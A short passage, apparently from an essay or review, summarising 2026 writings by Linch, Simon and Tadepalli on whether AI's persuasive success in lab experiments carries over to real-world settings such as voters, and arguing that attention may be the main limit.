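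Several writers doubt that AI's success at persuasion in experiments carries over to ordinary life. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks it probably doesn't yet, but adds that persuasion is much harder to measure than mathematical ability. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI can win a debate but can't make people listen. Participants in an experiment have agreed to the conversation, while a voter can close the window after the first line. If attention is the main obstacle, a mind that always knew the best thing to say might persuade few more voters than a good canvasser.
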